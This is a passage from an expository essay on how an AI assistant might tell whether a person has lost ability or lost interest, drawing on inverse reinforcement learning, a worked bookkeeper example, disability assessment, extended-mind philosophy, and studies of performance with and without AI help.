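Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. By this measure, the second and fourth explanations are among the simplest, since a program can build them from the behavior with very little extra code. The third is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner. These results hold for any programming language that can express these basic operations in little code.

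They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. Even if they are wrong about this, simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a system that only imitates a person can work well even if it infers the wrong goals. Such a system does not need the shared assumptions, but an assistant that has to decide whether to help with a goal does, because it has to identify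 the goal correctly.

### What assumptions buy

It can be useful to assume that we know what the person wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game. The researchers could then use the direction of each serve to infer how players thought their choices affected their chance of winning.

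We can also calculate what a person's options are worth to them from their choices, if we already know what they believe, how much they discount the future and the value to them of one option in each situation. But Rawat and Rust warn that if we assume the wrong value for that one option, the model may fit past behavior perfectly and still make false predictions when circumstances change.

An observer can also learn more by changing the circumstances. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who can choose the environments needs only a few experiments to determine a person's reward function, apart from its scale and an added constant. But their proof assumes that the person always acts optimally, which rules out any loss of ability.

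*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that the Boltzmann model of imperfect choice tolerates a wrong β, the number that sets how reliably a person picks better actions. With unlimited data, the inferred goals would still rank all possible ways of behaving as the person does. So if someone merely becomes more erratic in every situation, we won't mistake this for a change of goals. But no standard model tolerates a wrong account of what the person's actions lead to. An injured wrist changes what actions lead to, because the same attempt to press a key may now hit its neighbor. Skalse and Abate require the ranking to be exactly right, though they expect that small errors about what actions lead to would usually do little harm.

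Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study small errors directly. They first prove that when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the human model can make the inferred reward wildly wrong. Their proof uses a contrived person who departs from the model at precisely the actions that the observer happens to see. For people whose behavior responds smoothly to rewards, in a sense that they define, they prove a reassuring limit:

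expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the error in the human model, measured as the average difference between the person's assumed and actual behavior, and c is larger when the person's actions distinguish more sharply between similar rewards. Halving D therefore halves the limit.

Hong and colleagues also tested this with Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with thrusters. They used simulated players who were still learning and a model trained on data from ten real people. In both cases, the inferred reward was more accurate when the assumed behavior was closer to the actual behavior. But each simulated learner stayed at one stage of training, and the theorem assumes that a correct human model would identify the reward. The theorem shows how much harm a slightly outdated estimate of ability can do, but not how to get a better one.

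Larger errors can do serious damage. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could look only a few steps ahead, so they headed for the one reward they could foresee. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice was evidence that the other reward was not worth much more.

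A similar mistake occurs when a machine assumes a person has options they don't have. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, most errors about a person's options did no harm, but a few were very harmful. The worst occurred when the robot assumed the person had an excellent option they lacked and also overlooked some they had. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst one on the robot's list, and the robot infers the opposite of what they want. An assistant with an outdated estimate of a person's capability risks the same error, because it still counts options the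 person has lost.

### A task to attempt or skip

Suppose the bookkeeper can either attempt a foreign-currency account or pass it to a colleague. Passing it on is worth 0 to her, and attempting it is worth:

net value = pR − c

Here p is her chance of success, R is what success is worth to her, and c is the cost of the effort. At first p is 0.8, R is 10 and c is 3, so the net value is 5. Later it falls to 1. This could be because her chance of success has halved to 0.4, or because success is now worth only 5 to her:

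- Lost ability: 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1
- Lost interest: 0.8 × 5 − 3 = 1

Under the Boltzmann model with a β of 1, she used to attempt 99% of these accounts and now attempts 73%. The assistant observes the same drop in both cases.

Making success twice as valuable to her would not distinguish the two explanations. Her choices depend only on the product of p and R, which would rise from 4 to 8 either way and bring the net value back to 5. A flat bonus of 5 for each success does distinguish them, because it adds 5p:

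- Lost ability: 0.4 × (10 + 5) − 3 = 3
- Lost interest: 0.8 × (5 + 5) − 3 = 5

She would attempt 95% of the accounts if she had lost ability and 99% if she had lost interest, so it might take a hundred offers to tell the two apart. The assistant could get a clearer answer by also offering her 4 for each account she passes on. The rates would then be 27% and 73%, and about ten offers would usually be enough.

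The bonus test requires some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't avoid, such as that she values the bonus at its face value. It measures how likely she thinks she is to succeed, which may differ from her actual chance. To find the actual chance, we need her success rate on the accounts she attempts. The table shows what we can infer from the two tests together.

| What has changed | Net value now | Net value with bonus | Success rate on attempts |
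|---|---|---|---|
| She is less able and knows it | 1 | 3 | 40% |
| She is as able as before but has lost confidence | 1 | 3 | 80% |
| Success is worth less to her | 1 | 5 | 80% |
| The effort costs her more (7 instead of 3) | 1 | 5 | 80% |
| She is less able but hasn't noticed | 5 | 9 | 40% |

The third and fourth rows are identical, so neither test can distinguish lost interest from a stronger dislike of effort, which tiredness might cause. Halving the effort the work takes would separate them, because the net value would rise to 2.5 in the third row and 4.5 in the fourth. If she had a more attractive use for her time, such as a new project, the results would also match the third row.

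The success rate is a good guide to her ability only if she puts in the same effort as before. Suppose she can also do an account quickly, with a 50% chance of success and an effort cost of 1. When success is worth 10, careful work gives her a net value of 5 and quick work gives 4, so she works carefully. When success is worth 5, careful work gives 1 and quick work gives 1.5, so she switches to quick work. Her success rate drops to 50%, although she could still get 80% right. The bonus would reveal this by making careful work worthwhile again, which would bring her success rate back to 80%.

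Losing interest can also raise her success rate. Suppose half of the accounts are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. When success is worth 10 to her, she attempts them all and gets 70% right. When it is worth 5, only the easy ones are worth the effort, and she gets 90% of her attempts right.

### Signs in everyday work

An employer is unlikely to pay a bookkeeper to take part in such experiments, so an assistant will mostly have to rely on signs that are easier to observe, such as whether people get things wrong or leave them undone. Errors can suggest lost ability and gaps can suggest lost interest, but people also skip what they expect to fail, and a bored person may guess instead of leaving a blank when there is no penalty for a wrong answer. Lower persistence after using AI can also add to the gaps.

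Speed provides further evidence. Psychologists often model quick choices as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence, which continues until the total reaches a limit on one side or the other. Let v be the quality of the evidence and a the distance between the two limits, which represents the person's caution. In standard units, with no initial bias:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

average decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2)

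With v = 1 and a = 2, a person gets 88% right and takes 0.76 seconds. If the quality of their evidence (v) halves, accuracy drops to 73% and decisions take 0.92 seconds. If their caution (a) halves instead, accuracy also drops to 73%, but decisions take only 0.23 seconds. When accuracy falls, slower decisions therefore suggest lost ability and faster ones suggest haste. However, the model suits decisions that take a second or two better than tasks like reconciling accounts, and inattention can lower the quality of evidence just as lost skill does.

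Designers of school tests use response times in a cruder way. In 2006 Wise and DeMars proposed a model that treats any answer given too quickly for the student to have read the question as a random guess. Suppose a student who can answer 70% of the questions on a 40-question test guesses at 10 of them, with four options each. Their expected score is 23.5, or 59%. By ignoring the rapid guesses, the model recovers the 70%. But it can't detect students who work slowly without trying. Other students guess quickly because they see at once that a question is beyond them. Ignoring those guesses leaves mostly easier questions, so the model will overestimate these students' ability unless it fully accounts for the questions' difficulty.

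Another option is to offer an easier version of the task. If the easier version doubles the less able bookkeeper's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, its net value to her is 5. For the bookkeeper who has lost interest, the chance rises from 0.8 to 0.95, and the net value is only 1.75. But easier work usually takes less effort too. If effort falls from 3 to 1, the net values are 7 and 3.75, and the bookkeeper would attempt nearly every account in either case.

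The assistant can also ask the bookkeeper, which takes her very little time. She may know that she has a new project or that her wrist hurts. But she may not have noticed a decline, or she may hide it if her employer can read the answer. She may also sincerely say that she no longer cares about work that she would enjoy if she could still do it well.

### Learning from failures and false beliefs

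People cope with this ambiguity from an early age. They assume that others weigh the rewards of an action against its costs, which psychologists call the "naive utility calculus". In experiments that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues published in 2015, five- and six-year-olds who knew what puppets liked could infer from the puppets' choices which puppets were more competent. When they knew how competent the puppets were, they could infer what the puppets liked. In each case the children needed to know either the puppets' preferences or their competence before they could infer the other.

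Machines can infer a person's goal from a failed attempt in a similar way if they have a model of how people fail. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who plans only a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. One test uses a maze in which each key opens one door and the goal is one of three gems. In one example, the player spends their only key on a door near the blue gem without realizing that they need two more keys. They can no longer reach the gem, but the system correctly infers that they wanted it, because a person with limited foresight would make this mistake when heading for the blue gem but not for the others.

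When simulated players were three quarters of the way through the maze, the system identified the right gem 74% of the time. A standard method that assumed Boltzmann choices did no better than chance, mainly because the maze was too large for its calculations. With five real people, the system was right 79% of the time.

These results depend on a roughly correct assumption about how well people plan. In one test, the simulated players considered about 8 positions on average before acting, while the system assumed about 38, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 53%. Some of this drop was unavoidable, since poor planners behave more randomly and reveal less about their goals. But the drop suggests that an assistant should update its estimate of a person's ability before it concludes that their goals have changed.

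People can also fail because they misunderstand how a system responds. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat apparently bad actions as good actions under false beliefs. Their method has two stages:

1. It observes people on tasks with known goals and finds the beliefs under which their actions would make the most sense.
2. On new tasks, it uses those beliefs to work out what the person is trying to do.

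The first stage needs several different goals. With only one, a method could explain any behavior by assuming the person believed every action leads to the goal.

Reddy and colleagues tried this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites. The players crashed often, and their actions fitted a slower version of the game better than the real one. The researchers then added an assistant that worked out where each player expected a command to take the craft and chose the command that would actually take it there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

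The players' own reports would have been a poor guide to the problem. Without help, they kept crashing, yet they leaned toward agreeing that they intuitively understood the game's physics (average rating 4.58).

The method assumes that the user's beliefs stay fixed. If a player gradually learns how the thrusters work, an assistant that keeps correcting for the old mistake will start to cause errors. The bookkeeper's assistant would also cause errors if it kept reversing her currency conversions after she had learned to do them properly.

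### When goals follow ability

So far we have supposed that either ability or goals changed, but one change often causes the other. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people unconsciously adjust to what they can get.

Suppose the bookkeeper's chance of success falls to 0.4 and, as she gets used to failing, the value she places on success falls from 10 to 6. Attempting an account now has a net value of −0.6, so she usually passes it on. If asked, she may truthfully say she doesn't much care about foreign-currency work. But if training brings her chance of success back to 0.8, the net value rises to 1.8 and she will usually attempt these accounts again. If the value she places on success has fallen to 3 by then, the same training leaves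 the net value at −0.6, so help that would have worked earlier may fail.

Elster suggests that adaptive preferences, unlike those that come from learning about the alternatives, tend to reverse when the lost option returns. An assistant can't tell the two apart from a person's current wishes alone, but it could restore the option for a while and see whether the person's interest comes back.

Giving up a goal can also be a sensible response to losing ability. In 1990 the psychologists Paul and Margret Baltes described successful aging as a combination of selecting fewer goals, practicing what those goals require and compensating for losses. Their best-known example is the pianist Arthur Rubinstein, who in old age played fewer pieces, practiced them more, and slowed down before fast passages to make them sound faster. An assistant that noticed only the shorter list of pieces might conclude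 that his tastes had narrowed, or it might miss his decline if it judged him by his concerts.

Timothy Salthouse measured this kind of compensation in a 1984 study of 74 typists aged 19 to 72. The older typists were slower at tapping a finger and reacting to a signal, but they typed as fast as the younger ones, apparently because they looked further ahead in the text. A record of typing speed would therefore show no decline. But if new software displayed only a few characters at a time, the older typists would probably slow down more than the younger ones. Salthouse did not follow the same people over time, so the older typists who remained in the job may always have been unusually good at looking ahead.

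### What each mistake costs

If the assistant mistakes lost ability for lost interest, it withholds help that the person wants. If it makes the opposite mistake, it pushes unwanted help on them and may record a decline that never happened.

In the bookkeeper example, suppose training would restore her chance of success to 0.8 but place a burden of 2 on her in time and trouble. We count the benefit on only one account to keep the arithmetic simple. If she has lost ability, training raises the net value from 1 to 5, a gain of 2 after subtracting the burden. If she has lost interest, her chance of success is already 0.8, so she loses 2. Training is therefore worth offering only if lost ability is the more likely explanation. If both explanations are equally likely, a question that reliably settles which is right is worth asking as long as its burden on her is less than 1.

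This calculation leaves out the later effects of each mistake. A person who gets unwanted help can complain or turn it off, and the assistant then learns of its mistake. If the assistant wrongly concludes that she has lost interest and stops sending her foreign-currency accounts, it gets no results that could correct it, as when a system stops handing cases to a tired person. She also gets less practice, so her ability may decline further, and she may come to want the work less. The mistaken belief could then gradually become true, so occasional checks are useful here too.

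### Whether a model of capability can leave goals out

If goals and abilities are hard to separate, an assistant may not always be able to model what people can do without knowing what they want. This approach works well for facts about the world, such as whether the accounting program is running or whether the bookkeeper has permission to open a file, because these do not depend on her goals.

It is less convincing for skill. Suppose she leaves differences of less than five dollars uncorrected. She succeeds 70% of the time if she is trying to make every account match exactly, and 95% of the time if she is trying to get within five dollars. The same records give two estimates of her ability, and the assistant can't choose between them without knowing what she was trying to do. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power doesn't depend on which goal she holds now, but the assistant still has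 to get a model of how she would act for each possible goal.

A method that only counts the outcomes within her reach avoids this problem, but the panel with the wrong labels showed that such a count does not measure capability.

Reddy and colleagues' experiments suggest a compromise, which is to learn beliefs first from tasks with known goals. In a simulated navigation task, their method, which took this approach, did much better than a rival method that tried to learn goals and beliefs at the same time, though the rival still did better than guessing. They note that their method could in principle learn beliefs without known goals, but that this is usually too hard in practice.

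An assistant may therefore be able to treat a person's goals as unknown most of the time if it sometimes sees them work toward a goal that everyone has agreed on. The bookkeeper's planned trials would work for this if her instructions said whether small differences count as errors. The assistant would have to repeat the trials because her ability keeps changing. For goals that nobody sets as a task, such as being a good friend, the assistant would have to rely on assumptions about how people pursue them.

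## How tools and surroundings change ability, and which baseline to measure

When the bookkeeper does her planned trials without the AI assistant, she still has the accounting program, a calculator, her notes on difficult suppliers and her glasses. If she lost the program and worked from paper, she might get 40% of accounts right instead of 70%. Without her glasses, she might get none right. In *Person-plus* (1993), the education researcher David Perkins observes that even schools, which try to test what students can do by themselves, test what they can do with paper and pencil. Every ability depends on some tools and surroundings, so an estimate of ability means little unless we specify them.

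### Ability in a standard setting and in daily life

Health workers face this problem when they assess disability. Many of them use the International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF), which the World Health Assembly approved in 2001. As WHO's *The ICF* (2024) explains, it separates two things:

- **capacity:** what a person can do in a standardized environment, such as a clinic
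- **performance:** what the person actually does in their usual environment

Performance is how someone usually manages in daily life, not the result of a single attempt. Assessors can rate capacity and performance on a scale from 0 (no problem) to 4 (complete problem). A man rated 1 for moving around a clinic may be rated 3 at home if he lives on the fourth floor without an elevator. Another man's rating may improve from 3 in the clinic to 1 at home, where he has rails and a walking frame. WHO treats the gap between the two ratings as a guide to what changing the environment could achieve. In its example, two men with spinal cord injuries both have difficulty walking. Inaccessible buildings and public transport restrict one man's working life. The other has suitable buildings, equipment and family support, and takes part in work and sport without problems.

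The ICF also has optional codes for capacity with assistance and for performance without it. For the bookkeeper, the four measurements might look like this:

| | Without the AI assistant | With the AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet test room | 78% | 96% |
| Her own noisy office | 70% | 95% |

Moving to a quiet room would raise her score by 8 points without the assistant but by only 1 point with it. A manager who looked only at her results with the assistant would see little reason to reduce the noise.

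Assessors can't always measure a person's unaided ability by removing a tool. They can take away a walking stick and watch someone walk, but they can't safely remove an implanted device. Some abilities also exist only when a particular tool or other people are present. Assessors can't measure how well a person gets on with friends without the friends, or how well the bookkeeper catches the assistant's mistakes without the assistant.

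### Whether a reliable tool is part of the person

Some philosophers think a person's abilities can extend beyond their body. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers use the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees in the mind takes about a second. Turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would call the process thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should also call it thinking when a player uses the button, because the only difference is where the process happens.

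They extend the argument to memory. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did. They point to four features of his case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
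- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically trusts what he finds there.
- He accepted the information when he wrote it down.

They are less sure that the last feature is necessary.

What matters to Clark and Chalmers is that a resource is generally there when the person needs it. They answer the objection that someone could take Otto's notebook away, while Inga's memory goes everywhere with her, by pointing out that brains also fail, through injury, sleep or drink. They accept that there might be a problem if the notebook were often missing when Otto needed it. They also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious morally as interfering with the person. If so, taking a reliable assistant away from somebody who depends on it could be more like injuring them than inconveniencing them.

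In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that this view wrongly treats things connected to a cognitive process as part of it. A nerve that makes a muscle contract is closely connected to the muscle but isn't part of it. They want an account of what makes a process cognitive, and they propose that it must involve contents whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook fail this test, since they have meaning only because people have agreed on it. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains process information differently from the devices people use.

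Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher reply in *Cognitive Spread* that the argument for the extended mind never relied on connection alone. The notebook counts as part of the mind because it does the job of memory. A pencil used to write 2 + 2 = 4 only records an answer, but in long multiplication the positions of the digits on the page help produce it. They grant that the critics have raised a real question. A bungee jumper and the cord move as one system, but nobody thinks the jumper's mind extends into the cord.

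*From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a position between these two, called "embedded cognition". Its supporters accept that tools matter to thinking but deny that tools are literally parts of the mind.

We can measure capability without settling this dispute, because everyone in it can agree that Otto does worse without his notebook and that how often he will be without it matters. But the four features help show how an AI assistant differs from a notebook. The bookkeeper's assistant may be open on her screen all day, yet she has never checked most of what it tells her, and trusting it automatically would be a mistake because it is sometimes wrong. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark still holds that combining ourselves with outside resources is basic human nature. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes his idea of "extended cognitive hygiene", habits of critical judgment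 about which thinking to hand over, so that the tool improves a person's thinking instead of degrading it.

### Effects with a tool and effects of it

A tool can change what people achieve while they use it and what they can do afterwards. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, call these effects *with* a technology and effects *of* it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a pianist who plays more rhythmically while a metronome ticks, which is an effect with the metronome. If the pianist later keeps better time without it, that is an effect of it. Salomon and colleagues argue that both effects depend on how mindfully the person engages with the technology.

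In terms of capability:

effect with = aided capability now − unaided capability now

effect of = unaided capability now − what it would have been without the history of use

For the bookkeeper, the effect with the assistant is 95 − 70 = 25 points. The effect of the assistant is harder to find. Suppose she scored 74% a year ago, before the assistant arrived. Her unaided score has fallen by 4 points since then, but the effect of the assistant depends on what she would score now if she had never used it. If another year of ordinary practice would have raised her score to 78%, the assistant has lowered it by 8 points. If her firm has taken on more difficult clients, and she would have scored only 66% without the year of assistance, the assistant has raised it by 4 points.

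Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, compare a person's state after using AI with the state a different history would have produced, rather than with a fixed past level. That other history could include AI, such as a year with an assistant that gives hints instead of answers. They also point out that a gap between two groups can open or close because either group has changed, so an experimenter has to follow both.

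*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. But calculators may be a poor guide to the effects of newer tools. A student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a student can ask generative AI for the entire answer and hardly look at it. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", and *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the idea to explain why generative AI might reduce retention of knowledge when calculators had not. Trials that take AI away after a period of use are the most direct way to find out whether retention falls.

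### Four baselines and what each one answers

A baseline is the level against which we compare someone's present ability. The four common choices give very different figures for the bookkeeper.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | What could she do if she had nothing with her? | About 0% |
| Her usual tools, including the assistant | How well will an ordinary day go? | 95% |
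| Everything except the assistant | What does the assistant add, and how would she manage without it? | 70% |
| Her own past level, with the same tools as in the test today | Has she changed? | 74% a year ago, 70% now |

Accountants don't reconcile a company's accounts in their heads, so testing them on this without tools would be pointless. A no-tools baseline suits abilities people may need when they have nothing to hand, such as giving CPR or asking for directions in a foreign language.

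The usual-tools baseline is the most realistic, but we have to measure it with the actual person. Perkins criticizes what he calls the "fingertip effect", the belief that people will take advantage of a tool as soon as they have it. He cites studies in which students who got word processors used them mostly to correct spelling and grammar, while experienced writers also used them to rearrange their text. Similarly, the bookkeeper may not be 95% accurate when using an assistant that is 95% accurate by itself. Usual tools also change over time, as when accountants moved from paper ledgers to spreadsheets, so a person's score on this baseline can rise for years while their own skill stays the same.

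Removing only the assistant shows how much it contributes, as long as nothing replaces it. If the bookkeeper opens a different chatbot during the trial, the trial will measure how much better her usual assistant is than the other one. The tester therefore has to list what she may still use.

Comparing her with her own past shows that she has changed but not why, for the reasons Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give. The comparison must also use the same tools both times. Someone who compared her 74% last year with her tool-assisted 95% today would conclude that she had improved greatly, although her unaided capability has fallen.

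### When the assistant may be missing

An aided score and an unaided score can be combined into one figure if we know how often the assistant will be missing:

expected capability = (1 − q) × aided + q × unaided

Here q is the chance that the assistant is missing when the person needs it. Suppose Ana scores 0.95 with the assistant and 0.35 alone, while Ben scores 0.90 and 0.80. Ana's expected capability is 0.95 − 0.60q and Ben's is 0.90 − 0.10q. The two are equal, at 0.89, when q is 0.1. If the assistant is missing 1% of the time, Ana's expected capability is higher, at 0.944 to Ben's 0.899. If it is missing 25% of the time, Ben's is higher, at 0.875 to Ana's 0.80.

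Ben is better off whenever q is above 0.1, so a good estimate of q matters as much as good estimates of ability. A record of last month's outages will probably underestimate q because it leaves out rarer events that can last much longer, such as a professional exam, a price rise, a supplier going out of business or a new employer who bans the software.

The formula also gives unaided skill very little weight when the assistant is reliable. One point of aided capability is worth (1 − q)/q points of unaided capability, or 19 points when q is 0.05. A system that maximized this figure would let the bookkeeper's unaided accuracy fall from 70% to 52% to raise her aided accuracy from 95% to 96%. That might be acceptable for accounts that somebody can correct later. For a pilot or a surgeon, whose failures can kill people, it makes more sense to set a minimum for unaided capability and keep to it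 however small q is.

Assistants may also fail when the work is hardest. If the assistant's servers tend to overload at the end of the quarter, when most of the bookkeeper's accounts are hard, the unaided figure in the formula should be closer to the 0.40 she scores on hard accounts than to her overall 0.70.

### A puzzle experiment with hints for sale

Wu and colleagues tested whether people's unaided performance can be worked out from their results with help, using their logic-puzzle experiment with 124 people. In each puzzle, participants had to put six objects in order using five rules. They had two attempts, and after the first they learned how many objects were in the right place but not which ones. They saw the solution at the end, and some objects carried markings that hinted at their positions, so people could improve with practice.

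The experiment had three phases:

1. a test of about 8 minutes without help
2. 20 minutes of puzzles, in which some people could buy hints
3. another test like the one in phase 1, again without help

The researchers randomly assigned people to get no hints, or hints at either 0.1 or 0.18 points each. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents in phase 2, so a hint cost about 1.5 or 2.7 cents. Each hint gave the position of one randomly chosen object. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right, though the researchers did not tell participants this.

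Their main measure was the number of correctly placed objects per minute. These are the results for the three randomized groups:

| Group | People | Hints bought, on average | Improvement from phase 1 to phase 3 (objects per minute) | Seconds per puzzle in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 42 | none | 1.95 | 92 |
| Hints at 0.18 points | 39 | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Hints at 0.1 points | 43 | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 |

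The pattern suggests that people use more help and learn less when help is cheap, but the evidence for both effects is weak. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and accepted p-values below 0.10 for both the number of hints and the cheap-hint group's smaller improvement compared with the no-hint group. Ordinary two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.14 and 0.20, so chance could easily explain either difference.

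The evidence that the cheap-hint group solved problems more slowly is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.01 against the no-hint group. Accuracy in phase 3 was nearly the same in all three groups. People with expensive hints were slightly faster than people with none, so having help available did not by itself slow people down. The comparison is not perfectly random, because the researchers dropped eight people whose reports of using the AI did not match the logs, and a mismatch was possible only in the groups with access to the AI.

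Other results are only correlational, because they compare people who chose to buy hints with people who bought none, either by choice or because they had no access. In phase 3, buyers placed 3.42 objects a minute and the others placed 3.86. People who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to buy hints, which would produce a gap even if the hints did no harm.

The finding most relevant to baselines is also of this kind. Predictions of phase 3 speed from phase 2 speed were 0.22 correct objects a minute too high for people who had bought hints (about 6% of their actual speed) and 0.15 too low for everyone else. If a single line fitted to two groups overestimates one, it normally underestimates the other, so the gap of 0.37 between the two errors is more informative than either error alone. Of two people with the same phase 2 score, one who had bought hints would on average be about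 that much slower in phase 3 than one who had not. The researchers do not report a significance test for this gap, but we would expect a gap in this direction if hints raise the score at the time more than they raise skill.

To look for the cause, Wu and colleagues estimated each person's latent skill, θ, before and after the middle phase. Skill affects both accuracy and time:

accuracy = average accuracy + θ + noise

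log of time taken = average log time − θ + noise

A person's skill in phase 3 is their skill in phase 1 plus a change, which the model predicts from where they started and how much they worked alone:

change = α₀ + α₁ × θ in phase 1 + α₂ × solo share + noise

The solo share is the fraction of solving time in phase 2 that a person spent working before asking for help. It is 100% for anyone who never asked. The researchers scaled each measure so that one unit is one standard deviation.

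Skill rose by 0.67 for an average person and by less for people who started with more skill. People whose solo share was one standard deviation above average gained an additional 0.125, about a fifth of the average improvement. The 95% interval for this coefficient ran from 0.002 to 0.246, and it widened to include zero when the researchers added the randomized groups to the model. In a separate version of the model, the number of hints had no relationship with the change in skill.

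Wu and colleagues conclude that how much independent reasoning people keep doing matters more than how often they ask for help. This is plausible, but the study can't establish it, because participants chose how long to think before asking, and those who thought longer may have been more motivated. The models also predicted new participants' results almost equally well whether they used the solo share or the number of hints. A future experiment could test the conclusion by making some participants wait two minutes before they can buy a hint.

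### Why unaided baselines are getting harder to obtain

Wu and colleagues could measure unaided ability because they recruited people for an hour of unfamiliar puzzles. Getting professionals to give up a tool they use every day is much harder. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found this when it tried to repeat a study of programmers.

In the first study, which used data from February to June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The second study began in August 2025 and included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, but both intervals included zero.

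METR does not trust these new figures, because developers' reluctance to work without AI distorted who took part and what they did. More developers refused to join a study that required them to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some left their no-AI tasks unfinished, and one developer completed none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

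The choice of tasks can greatly change how much time a study finds that AI saves. Suppose 60% of a developer's tasks take 2 hours with AI and 2.2 hours without it, while the other 40% take 2 hours with AI and 6 without. Across all her work, AI cuts the average time from 3.7 hours to 2, a saving of 46%. If she submits only tasks from the first group, the study will find a saving of 9%.

METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speed-up. The same selection makes developers look more capable without AI than they are, because it excludes the people and tasks that would do worst without AI. METR thinks this affects only a minority of developers and tasks, but they include the heaviest users of AI, whose unaided ability we would most like to know.

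METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but this would put off even more people and make real effects harder to detect. Questionnaires and records of normal work avoid taking AI away from anyone, but METR's earlier research found that developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable.

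Even people who agree to work without a familiar tool may do worse at first than they would after a short time to adjust. One developer in the METR study compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A person doing that may not know the bus routes on the first day, but can learn them. The bookkeeper may have stopped keeping notes on suppliers because the assistant stores the details. On her first morning without it, she might get 55% of accounts right, and a week later, with new notes, 70%.

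Her firm can use the 55% to predict how she would do in a sudden outage, and the 70% to predict how she would do if it cancelled the subscription. It would be wrong to treat the 55% as her lasting ability, or to blame the whole drop from 95% on lost skill. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that a person can do worse without a useful resource even if using it never changed them.

Wu and colleagues' experiment may contain a little of this effect. Their last test came after only a short break, so some of the extra 20 seconds per puzzle in the cheap-hint group could be time spent readjusting. Repeating the test the next day would have helped show whether the slowdown lasted.

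A fairer test of the bookkeeper's lasting ability would include advance notice, the checklists she used before the assistant arrived, and enough time for her score to settle. But if her score climbs during the test, she may be relearning a lost skill as well as getting used to a different way of working. Comparing her with bookkeepers who never had an assistant, but who have just had to change accounting programs, would give some idea of how much disruption alone can lower a score.

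## What experiments find when AI help is taken away

Suppose the bookkeeper does worse without her assistant than a colleague who never had one, even after she has had time to adjust. She may have lost skill, or she may never have learned something her colleague picked up by doing the work. She may also be just as able as her colleague but quicker to give up.

To show that people have lost a skill, researchers need those people's earlier unaided results and a comparison group that kept working without AI. To show that people failed to learn, researchers need only start with beginners and randomly assign who gets AI help. To measure persistence, they need some record of people giving up.

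### Students and programmers learning something new

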